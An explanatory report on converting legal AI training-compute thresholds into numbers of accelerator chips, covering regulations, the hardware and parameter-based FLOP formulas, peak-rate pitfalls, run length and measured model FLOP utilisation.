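# How many AI chips it takes to reach 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP of training compute

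## What is a training-compute threshold, and why convert it into chips?

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in a law, bill or treaty proposal. A developer who uses more than that number to train an AI model has extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting incidents. Lawmakers most often use 10^25 and 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 25 or 26 zeros). An inspector can't see how many operations a building full of computers has performed by walking through it, so anyone who wants to enforce a threshold through the hardware has to know how many chips, running for how long, would reach it.

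### The terms

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is a total number of FLOP, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip with a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, or about 605,000 seconds, one A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. It would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP and ten thousand to reach 10^26, which is why developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

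A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training uses data to adjust these parameters so that the model performs better. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The arithmetic needed for each token increases with the number of parameters, so training compute (the total FLOP a developer uses to train a model) grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens.

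Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and honest assistant. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

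The chips are accelerators, processors built for the matrix arithmetic that AI relies on. A group of them working together is a cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses that word for any amount of computing power that can work as a single system, even when its parts are far apart. In practice, developers mostly keep the parts in one large data centre, because communication over distance reduces efficiency.

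### The thresholds at the end of 2026

The 10^26 threshold comes from US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to notify the government when they planned or began work on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, report how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A separate clause covered large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the 10^26 threshold.

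California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Large developers of these models must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent. New York's RAISE Act, as amended on 27 March 2026, uses the same threshold. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) groups Illinois's law, SB 315, with these two as an attempt to govern frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

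The European Union has two training-compute thresholds. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it generates text, images or video. Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so could pose systemic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a whole society. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, the provider of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Rijo adds that the notice is due within two weeks of crossing the threshold.

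Two federal texts under discussion in Washington at the end of 2026 set different compute thresholds. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, uses 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic (2026) recommended 10^25 in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of policy proposals from June. Anthropic then turned the framework into draft legislation and shared it with a few congressional offices, according to a statement by its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the statement at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

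Anthropic's draft AI safety bill leaked in October. The investor David Sacks objected that it would eventually cover much smaller companies, in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) connects to the draft's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the wording on when federal law overrides state law, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), but the promised changes did not include the threshold.

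Most of these texts combine the FLOP threshold with a test of the developer's size, so that a small company does not take on the full set of duties by training one large model.

| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Line | Size test for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Commission guidelines | 10^23 | None |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | In force | 10^25 | None |
| California SB 53 | Enacted | 10^26 | "Large" developers: over $500 million revenue a year |
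| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue a year |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | 10^26 | "Large" developers: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI development spending in 36 months |
| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal, basis of the leaked draft | 10^25 | Over $500 million AI revenue, or over $1 billion AI research and development spending, a year |
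| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10^26 | None |

None of these texts uses 10^27, which is roughly the scale of the largest training runs. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will train a model with 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. When the question opened in September 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest model it knew of, Grok 4, had used half that amount, 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

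The laws also differ in which operations they count. The EU's article refers only to floating-point operations, while California's law and the FRONTIER Act cover "integer or floating-point operations", so they would still apply to a developer who switched training to whole-number arithmetic. Both American texts include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. A recital of the EU Act does too, and it also includes the generation of synthetic data (training text that a model writes).

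Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pretraining compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of, so leaving it out changed little. A year later, in a Joint Research Centre study, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, and then allowing specific exclusions. Reasoning models had appeared in the meantime, and Erben and colleagues admit that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

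### Why regulators count operations

A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, so a regulator can use it before there is a model to test. Testing a model is a better guide to its risk than counting operations, but it can't be done until the model exists, and the number of people who use the model is known even later. Erben and colleagues therefore propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pretraining. Outsiders can also check the compute figure, because a cloud company that rents out the chips knows roughly how much computing its customer bought, even without seeing the model.

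Compute also tracks cost, because chips and electricity are expensive. A high threshold therefore applies to companies that can afford lawyers and safety staff, and exempts most universities and start-ups.

The third reason is that training compute is linked to capability, though the evidence here is more mixed. Well-established relationships called scaling laws connect training compute to a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability can mean more harm if somebody misuses the model or it pursues aims its makers did not intend, but each of these links is weaker than the one before. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, still call compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities" and a cruder one for large-scale harm. Erben and colleagues think the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened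 further, because developers now also make models more capable by letting them reason for longer when in use and by training them on text that other models wrote.

A threshold picks out models that deserve a closer look, and that closer look should decide what the developer has to do. No experiment shows that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler say there is high uncertainty about the risk from models at any given level of compute, so a low threshold will catch harmless models and a high one will miss some harmful ones. The thresholds in force are round powers of ten. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest runs grow tenfold, enough to go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, in about twenty months.

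Erben and colleagues would therefore use the threshold to find the ten to twenty most advanced models at any time, instead of tying it to a fixed level of ability. By that standard, 10^25 is already somewhat low. Rijo cites Epoch AI's count of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above it by June 2025, although the count goes back to GPT-4 in March 2023 and some of those models were no longer near the frontier.

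It is also unclear whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Better training methods let developers build a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But there is a case for raising it if models just above the line prove harmless, or if cheaper chips bring many small organisations over it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official in charge could only increase the figure. Anthropic's framework, by contrast, suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities if dangerous models come to need fewer FLOP.

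### What a chip count adds

FLOP are hard to police because each operation is gone once a chip has performed it, and the developer holds both the plan for a training run and the logs from it. Erben and colleagues therefore include monitoring large clusters among the ways to verify training, along with protecting whistleblowers and comparing different estimates of the same run.

Chips are easier to regulate because an inspector can count and locate them, and a manufacturer can build controls into them. Sastry and colleagues argue that large-scale training is detectable because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. They add that an owner can deny people access to a physical chip, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. They also point out that a few companies dominate key steps in making the chips, so governments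 have only a few places to watch.

The measures they discuss include an international registry of AI chips, mandatory reporting by cloud providers, physical limits on the connections between chips, and a requirement that several parties approve risky training runs. They disagree considerably with one another about which measures would be desirable.

A registry or an inspection regime needs a lower limit on the number of chips it covers. Sastry and colleagues want to exclude small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy. If the limit is too high, a developer can use an unmonitored cluster to train the kind of model the threshold was meant to catch, and if it is too low, inspectors will have to visit university laboratories.

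A FLOP total alone does not determine that limit, because a developer can use fewer chips for longer. According to Heim and Koessler, one A100 running at its full rated speed would take about 53,000 weeks to perform 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand A100s would take a little over five weeks, and one thousand would take about a year. For 10^26 FLOP, ten thousand would take about a year. These figures are only a first indication, because real training runs more slowly than the rated speed and newer chips are much faster than the A100.

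The limit also depends on how much compute a worrying model needs, which is in dispute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) worried that lower compute needs could undermine proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring clusters. One of them, Plan A, would let research on algorithms stay public on the assumption that monitors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit it. If leading models need less compute than the planners assumed, some unmonitored clusters may also be large enough. backslashN hoped to have misunderstood the implications.

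## How is a FLOP threshold converted into a number of chips?

Heim and Koessler's A100 figures assumed full rated speed throughout. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so the conversion needs a further factor, utilisation. Erben and colleagues multiply four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak rate × seconds × utilisation

The peak rate is the FLOP/s on the chip's data sheet for the number format the developer trains in. Utilisation here means model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of the peak rate that goes into operations the model's training needs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers the same formula for working out whether a model is over the EU's thresholds. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each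 period and adds the results.

To find how many chips reach a given threshold, divide the threshold by what one chip can do:

chips = threshold ÷ (peak rate × seconds × MFU)

### One case worked through

Unless stated otherwise, the counts below assume a reference case of a 90-day run at 40% MFU, with numbers stored in BF16, a 16-bit format. An MFU of 40% is a reasonable middle value because Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as typical for language models, and Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, put AI labs at about 40% on very large 16-bit runs. The calculation for Nvidia's H100 and the 10^26 threshold is as follows.

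1. The H100's peak rate in BF16 is 989 trillion FLOP/s.
2. At 40% MFU, that leaves 989 trillion × 0.4 = 396 trillion FLOP/s of useful work.
3. Ninety days contain 90 × 24 × 3,600 = 7,776,000 seconds.
4. Over the run, one H100 performs 396 trillion × 7,776,000 = 3.08 × 10^21 FLOP.
5. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 ÷ (3.08 × 10^21), or about 32,500 H100s.

The first cluster with 100,000 H100s was xAI's in Memphis, which Erben and colleagues date to July 2024. At 40% MFU, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

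### Getting the peak rate right

The manufacturer publishes the chip's peak rate, but it is easy to copy a figure twice as high as it should be. Nvidia's specification for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, with an asterisk that means "with sparsity". Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a page for users of a computing cluster, explains that the values are half as large without it. Sparsity lets the chip skip half of the multiplications when two out of every four parameters are zero, but large training runs do not normally use it.

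The lower figure can also be calculated from the chip's design. Lockwood counts 528 tensor cores, the circuits that do the matrix arithmetic, in *peak FLOPS*. Each core performs 512 multiply-and-add steps per clock tick, and each step counts as two FLOP. At 1.83 billion ticks a second, the total is 989 trillion FLOP/s. Sparsity doesn't increase the amount of arithmetic the chip performs, so using the figure with sparsity, 1,979 trillion, in the formula gives 16,250 H100s for 10^26 FLOP, half the number actually needed.

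Nvidia's data sheets are inconsistent in how they report dense and sparse rates. The A100's lists both, 312 trillion FLOP/s dense and 624 trillion sparse. For the B200, Nvidia lists 36,000 trillion FLOP/s for a board of eight chips. According to a footnote, this is the sparse rate and the dense rate is half that, so a single B200 has a dense peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. The same page lists 32,000 trillion for the newer Rubin board, but this is a dense rate, so the board can look slower than the B200 board when it is actually faster.

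Chips sold under one name can also differ in speed. A slower version of the H100, which plugs into an ordinary server slot, reaches about 757 trillion FLOP/s, so 10^26 FLOP would take 42,500 of them in the reference case. A faster version of the B200, used in Nvidia's GB200 systems, reaches 2,500 trillion FLOP/s at 1,200 watts according to Lockwood, which lowers the count to 12,900. A registry of chips would therefore have to record the exact version of each chip.

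### The chip counts

With the dense BF16 rates from the current data sheets, the reference case gives these numbers:

| Chip | Peak rate (trillion FLOP/s) | FLOP per chip in 90 days | Chips for 10^25 | Chips for 10^26 | Chips for 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 9.7 × 10^20 | 10,300 | 103,000 | 1.03 million |
| H100 | 989 | 3.1 × 10^21 | 3,250 | 32,500 | 325,000 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 7.0 × 10^21 | 1,430 | 14,300 | 143,000 |

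The EU's 10^25 threshold corresponds to about 180 servers with eight B200s each, a small installation for the largest AI companies. The American 10^26 threshold takes ten times as many.

A chip count is of little use unless it specifies the type of chip. In 90 days, a cluster of 14,300 B200s reaches 10^26 FLOP, while 14,300 A100s reach only about 1.4 × 10^25. A rule that applied to any cluster of 14,300 AI chips would cover both.

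The table also assumes that every chip works on the training run for all 90 days. According to Patel and Nishball, operators of large clusters keep spare servers switched on to replace ones that break. An inspector would count the chips in those spares too, so a building that can sustain a 32,500-chip run will usually hold somewhat more than 32,500 chips.

### Why 90 days?

Epoch AI has collected the lengths of known training runs. Its list has six models above 10^25 FLOP, and all six runs lasted about three months:

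| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | 1.8 × 10^25 | 92 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | 1.1 × 10^25 | 104 |

Six runs is a small sample. The most recent of these models, Grok 3, came out in February 2025, and developers may well train for longer now. In a separate analysis of the largest language models, Epoch AI found that run length had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that continued from Grok 3's 90 days, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would last between five and six months. Ninety days is therefore well supported for the models that first crossed 10^25, but it may be too short for the newest ones. If so, the table's chip counts for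 them are too high.

A developer can usefully stretch a run only so far, because better chips and training methods appear while it is under way, and a competitor who starts later can use both. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a choice of when to start before a fixed deadline. If the compute a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year, the best run lasts 1/g years. The paper's estimate for hardware alone, g = 0.28, gives about three and a half years, and including better training methods shortens this to 1.2 years. With newer growth rates, Epoch AI puts the limit at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2, and expects the largest runs to reach it around 2027. A nine-month run would reach 10^26 FLOP on about 10,800 H100s, a third of the reference count. But this calculation assumes the developer wants the most compute for its money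 by a deadline. A developer trying to stay below a chip limit might accept a two-year run on 4,000 H100s and an out-of-date model at the end of it.

### How much the count moves

The next table shows how many H100s it takes to reach 10^26 FLOP in BF16 when the run length and the utilisation change.

| MFU | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 130,000 | 43,300 | 21,700 |
| 40% | 97,500 | 32,500 | 16,300 |
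| 50% | 78,000 | 26,000 | 13,000 |

The highest count is ten times the lowest for the same chip and threshold. Most of that difference comes from run length. Extending the run from 30 to 180 days divides the count by six, while raising MFU from 30% to 50% divides it by 1.7. Run length is also the easiest factor for a developer to change, since it only requires waiting longer, whereas raising utilisation requires engineering. A reporting rule that began at 20,000 H100s would easily cover the reference case but miss a 180-day run at the same utilisation.

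### Chip-hours

A chip-hour is one chip reserved for one hour, whether or not it does useful work. At 40% MFU, 10^26 FLOP takes about 223 million A100-hours, 70 million H100-hours or 31 million B200-hours, however the developer divides them between chips and days. Chip-hours vary less than chip counts because they don't depend on run length, which causes most of the spread above, but they still depend on the type of chip, the number format and the utilisation.

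Chip-hours are also more useful than a single chip count when the number of chips changes during training. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a language model of that name, records about 235,000 A100-hours of pretraining over 23 days, on a cluster that grew to 512 chips. Multiplying 512 chips by 23 days would give 283,000 hours, a fifth too many, because the average was only about 425 chips. Later stages lasted between 20 hours and ten days, some on 16 nodes or fewer. The whole project took about 250,000 chip-hours, which the developers converted into 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP using the speed they had measured in each stage.

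Developers tend to keep these records anyway, since they pay for computing by the hour. *EngGPT2* assumes a price of €2 per hour. At that price, 10^26 FLOP on A100s would cost around €445 million, though a buyer on that scale would probably negotiate a lower price. The European Commission also uses hours in its examples. For one language model, it took 370,000 H100-hours from the documentation, assumed 50% utilisation, and calculated about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP without needing to know how many chips the developer had or how long they ran.

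The result depends on which hours are counted. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists Nvidia H200 hours for each stage of training, about 53,000 in total, and leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. For one stage, which trained the model on long texts, the figure covers all the time the cluster was allocated, including startup and recovery from failures. If the hours include idle time, utilisation has to be averaged over that time too, or the formula will overstate the training compute.

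Chip-hours have a drawback for an inspector, who can see chips but has to get chip-hours from a cloud provider's bills, the developer's logs or some kind of meter. The number of chips does limit the total, because 32,500 H100s can't supply more than about 70 million chip-hours in 90 days. But Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips in a training run has grown only about 1.7-fold a year, much more slowly than training compute. Faster chips and longer runs account for the rest of the growth in compute.

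### Counting from the model instead

There is a second way to estimate training compute, which needs no information about the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations that training needs for each parameter and each token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how to change the parameters to reduce the error, takes another 4 FLOP, 2 to find the correction to the parameter and 2 to pass the error back to the previous layer. If a developer freezes some parameters, so that training leaves them unchanged, they need no correction and each takes 4 FLOP per token in total.

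Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this approximation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations is a convention, but it matters here because chip makers count the same way. Epoch AI converts compute figures from sources that count the pair as one operation, which would otherwise be half as large.

A developer reaches 10^26 FLOP by training a model with 500 billion active parameters on about 33 trillion tokens. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so if a model has 2 trillion parameters and uses 500 billion per token, only those 500 billion count in the formula. Tokens count every time the model trains on them. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trains on 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

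The approximation leaves out part of the work of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in the text. That work grows with the length of the text. In the formula that Kaplan and colleagues give, the omitted part, as a share of the rest, is the text length divided by twelve times the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside the model. For a width of 16,000, texts of 8,000 tokens add about 4% and texts of 131,000 tokens add about two-thirds. (The Commission's guidelines compare the text length with the number of parameters instead of the width. This looks like a slip, since any model with billions of parameters would pass.)

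In practice the error has been small, because developers have done most of their training on shorter texts. Erben and colleagues checked Llama 3.1 405B, which spent about 5% of its training on texts of 131,000 tokens. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. They would switch to a more detailed formula if developers began training mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

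### Which method should a regulator use?

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware formula, mainly because it is simple, works for any training technique and lets developers keep their methods secret. It doesn't require the model's architecture or the size of its training data, which are among the details companies guard most closely, and a cloud provider can confirm the chips and hours used. The formula also accounts for unusual training procedures automatically. For example, AlphaGo Zero had to evaluate thousands of possible moves before each update when learning the board game Go, and the hours its chips ran include that work.

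The same feature is a weakness when a law excludes some kinds of computation, because chip-hours do not distinguish operations used for techniques that count from those used for techniques that don't. Erben and colleagues therefore advise against excluding particular techniques. Counting a developer's own chips also misses work done elsewhere, such as when the developer pays to use another company's model over the internet. Detailed logs would be a burden because, in a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept the average number of chips, the average utilisation and the total running time.

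When developers disclose enough to use both methods, the results are usually close. Erben and colleagues report a typical difference of 1.4-fold across 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI's database. They say an earlier comparison, in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, found at most a twofold difference even when some inputs were guesses. In the reference case, an error of up to 1.4-fold in either direction would mean that the number of H100s could be anywhere from 23,000 to 46,000, rather than exactly 32,500.

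That is more than the Commission's guidelines allow. Developers may choose their method, provided that the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. Two developers could follow the guidelines in good faith, use different methods on the same model and get results on opposite sides of the threshold. In an annex, Erben and colleagues propose calculating both figures and taking the harmonic mean, a kind of average that is closer to the smaller number. This favours the developer when a model is near a threshold. With estimates of 0.7 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26, the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^26, just over the American threshold, and the harmonic mean is 0.93 × 10^26, just under it.

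Agreement between the two methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both often rely on the same operation count. A developer normally calculates MFU by multiplying the operations the model needs per token by the tokens processed per second, then dividing by the chips' peak rate. Putting that MFU into the hardware formula mostly returns the original operation count. The formula is an independent check only if the utilisation figure comes from somewhere else, such as other runs on similar chips. An outsider who knows the size of a cluster but nothing about the model has to use a figure of that kind.

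## How much of a chip's rated speed does training achieve?

An outsider estimating a run's utilisation from other runs will find published values from below 10% to above 60%. Part of that spread reflects real differences between runs, and part arises because people measure different things under similar names.

### What MFU measures

Written as a formula, model FLOP utilisation is:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak rate per chip)

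Suppose 1,000 H100s train a model with 70 billion active parameters at 942,000 tokens per second. At 6 FLOP per parameter, each token takes 420 billion FLOP, so the cluster does 3.96 × 10^17 FLOP/s of useful work. The cluster's peak BF16 rate is 9.89 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so its MFU is 40%.

Some developers calculate utilization by dividing training speed by the chip's peak rate for a different number format from the one they train in. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides by the BF16 peak even for training in a 4-bit format, so its result measures effective speed relative to that peak, not utilization of the 4-bit circuits.

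Hardware FLOP utilisation, unlike MFU, counts all the arithmetic the chips perform, including repeated work. Developers who are short of memory can discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them for the backward pass. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) reports an MFU of 42.1% for a model with 530 billion parameters on 2,240 A100s with full recomputation. Repeating the forward pass raises the work from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, so the hardware utilisation of the same run would be about 56%. Using 56% in the chip formula would overstate the training compute by a third.

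Monitoring tools also show a "GPU utilisation" figure, but it is of no use here because it measures the share of time the chip was running any program, however slowly. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) compared this figure with MFU in almost 3,000 short training runs on single chips. When the chips processed one text at a time, MFU was around 1%, while the Nvidia tools showed utilisation of 40–55%. On an AMD chip, the utilisation figure stayed at 100% throughout.

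Developers can get MFU wrong too. Engineers at Nvidia checked it against counters built into the chips, which record how often the tensor cores are active and the clock speed. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that one job on 288 chips had a stated MFU of 54%, while the counters gave 26%. The training software had miscounted the operations in an unusual model design, and the corrected MFU was 18%. The counters need no information about the model, so they could supply the independent utilisation figure that an inspector lacks. However, they include recomputed work, so they would tend to give an upper estimate.

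### Why chips fall short of the data sheet

An H100 can't sustain its rated speed even when it does nothing but multiply matrices. Its rating of 989 trillion FLOP/s is based on the tensor cores running at 1,830 MHz. When Pedersen and colleagues had an H100 multiply large BF16 matrices continuously, its clock averaged 1,352 MHz, because the chip slows down to stay within its power and temperature limits. At that clock speed, it can do at most about 730 trillion FLOP/s, or 74% of its rating. The chip also processes matrices in fixed-size blocks and fills incomplete blocks with zeros, which adds 2–3% of useless arithmetic on average for large matrices with convenient dimensions.

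A training run with an MFU of 40% therefore achieves more than half the speed the chip sustained in that test. The comparison is rough because a chip that pauses often during training draws less power and may run at a higher clock speed between pauses.

### Where the rest goes

The tensor cores can only multiply numbers that have arrived from the chip's memory. Large matrix multiplications use each number many times, which keeps the cores busy, but small ones don't, and other steps involve little arithmetic. This particularly affects mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their parameters into blocks called experts. A router sends each token to a few experts, so the multiplications are smaller and the chips spend time sorting tokens. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts matrix multiplication at about 70% of running time for Llama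 3 405B, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token), and under 50% for the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3.

Communication between chips also takes time. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split it across many chips, which have to exchange results at every step. Links inside a server or rack are about ten times as fast as links between servers or racks. Without special measures, exchanges between DeepSeek-V3's experts can take up to 60% of training time. Developers hide much of this time by sending one set of results while the chips compute the next. *MegaScale* (2024), which describes a ByteDance training system, reports that this overlap raised MFU from 53.3% to 59.5% in a test on 256 chips.

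Developers often split a model by layers into stages, with each group of chips running one stage and passing its results to the next. The later stages idle until the first batch reaches them, and the early ones idle after finishing the last batch. With 8 stages and 64 small batches, each stage works for 64 of 71 time slots and idles for the other 7, a loss of about 10%. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) raised throughput by 10% or more by giving each chip several short groups of layers instead of one long one.

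Mixture-of-experts models also lose time when the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, because the other chips have to wait for the chips that hold those experts. Nvidia's benchmarks exclude this loss by forcing the router to spread tokens evenly, so real runs will probably achieve a somewhat smaller share of the rated speed.

Full recomputation lengthens a run by 30–40%. Korthikanti and colleagues cut this to about 2% for their largest models, mainly by recomputing only a part of attention that takes a lot of memory but little arithmetic. Together with a better way of dividing the work, this raised the MFU of their 530-billion-parameter model from 42.1% to 54.2%. Training on chips with more memory may not require recomputation at all. Reflection, an AI company, trained its mixture-of-experts model Beam on Nvidia's GB300 systems and, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*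 (2026), used no recomputation in pretraining.

The chips in a training run have to wait for one another, so a few slow machines slow down the whole run. At ByteDance, about 0.5% of machines were markedly slower than the others, and some took 10% longer to do the same calculation. Removing them raised MFU by about 0.7 percentage points.

Most of these losses depend on software, so MFU can rise on the same chips. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that the MFU of a model the size of GPT-3 on 128 H100s rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% in December with successive versions of Nvidia's software. With gains like this, a cluster that needs more than 90 days to reach a threshold could, a year later, reach it within 90 days.

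### Measured values

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an MFU of 46% for Google's PaLM, a dense model from 2022 that is the usual historical reference point. The table compares this figure with later measurements. For Nvidia's benchmarks, the MFU is the published speed per chip divided by the chip's dense BF16 peak.

| Model | Chips | Format | MFU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
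| PaLM 540B, dense | 6,144 TPU v4 | 16-bit | 46% | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* |
| 175B model, dense | 12,288 of the A100's generation | 16-bit | 55% | *MegaScale* |
| Llama 3 405B, dense, benchmark | 576 to 2,304 H100 | BF16 | about 54% | Patel and Nishball |
| Qwen3-235B, mixture-of-experts, benchmark | 256 H100 | BF16 | 32% | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
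| Qwen3-235B, mixture-of-experts, benchmark | 256 GB200 | BF16 | 30% | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
| DeepSeek-V3, mixture-of-experts, benchmark | 256 GB200 | BF16 | 34% | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
| Beam, mixture-of-experts, full pretraining | 6,144 GB300 | BF16 | 21% steady, 18% average | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
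| 608 jobs at one research group | 8 to 5,888 H100 | BF16 peak | 25% average | Pedersen and colleagues |

Dense models reach roughly 45–55% of their chips' rated speed, and mixture-of-experts models reach 20–35%. Beam is at the low end, probably in part because it uses only 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters on each token, so each chip does little arithmetic relative to the data it moves. A developer may still prefer a mixture-of-experts model because it needs fewer FLOP for the same ability, but reaching a given number of FLOP takes more chips.

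Benchmarks overstate the speed that training usually achieves, because they are short runs tuned by specialists. Patel and Nishball's figure for Llama 3 405B comes from Nvidia's own cluster, whereas Meta reached about 41% when it trained the model on 16,000 H100s. The 608 jobs understate what a large training run can achieve, because 26 different users ran them, many on small clusters, and few are likely to have been tuned as carefully as a company's main model. A review elsewhere in Nvidia found that training on several large clusters averaged about 20% MFU, below the 35–50% that the reviewers considered healthy.

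Training on long texts lowers MFU further. Beam's MFU fell to 13.7% when Reflection trained it on texts of 32,000 tokens and to 7.7% at 512,000. Some of that fall occurs because Reflection's count leaves out attention's own arithmetic, which was about 2% of the total in pretraining but grows with the length of the text.

### Larger clusters and faster chips

Utilisation falls as a cluster grows, though how much depends on whether the batch (the amount of text the model processes before each update) grows too. With a fixed batch, adding chips leaves each one with less work, but they still have to communicate. Utilisation in *MegaScale* fell from 59.1% on 3,072 chips to 55.2% on 12,288, and with the older Megatron-LM software it fell from 48.7% to 41.2%.

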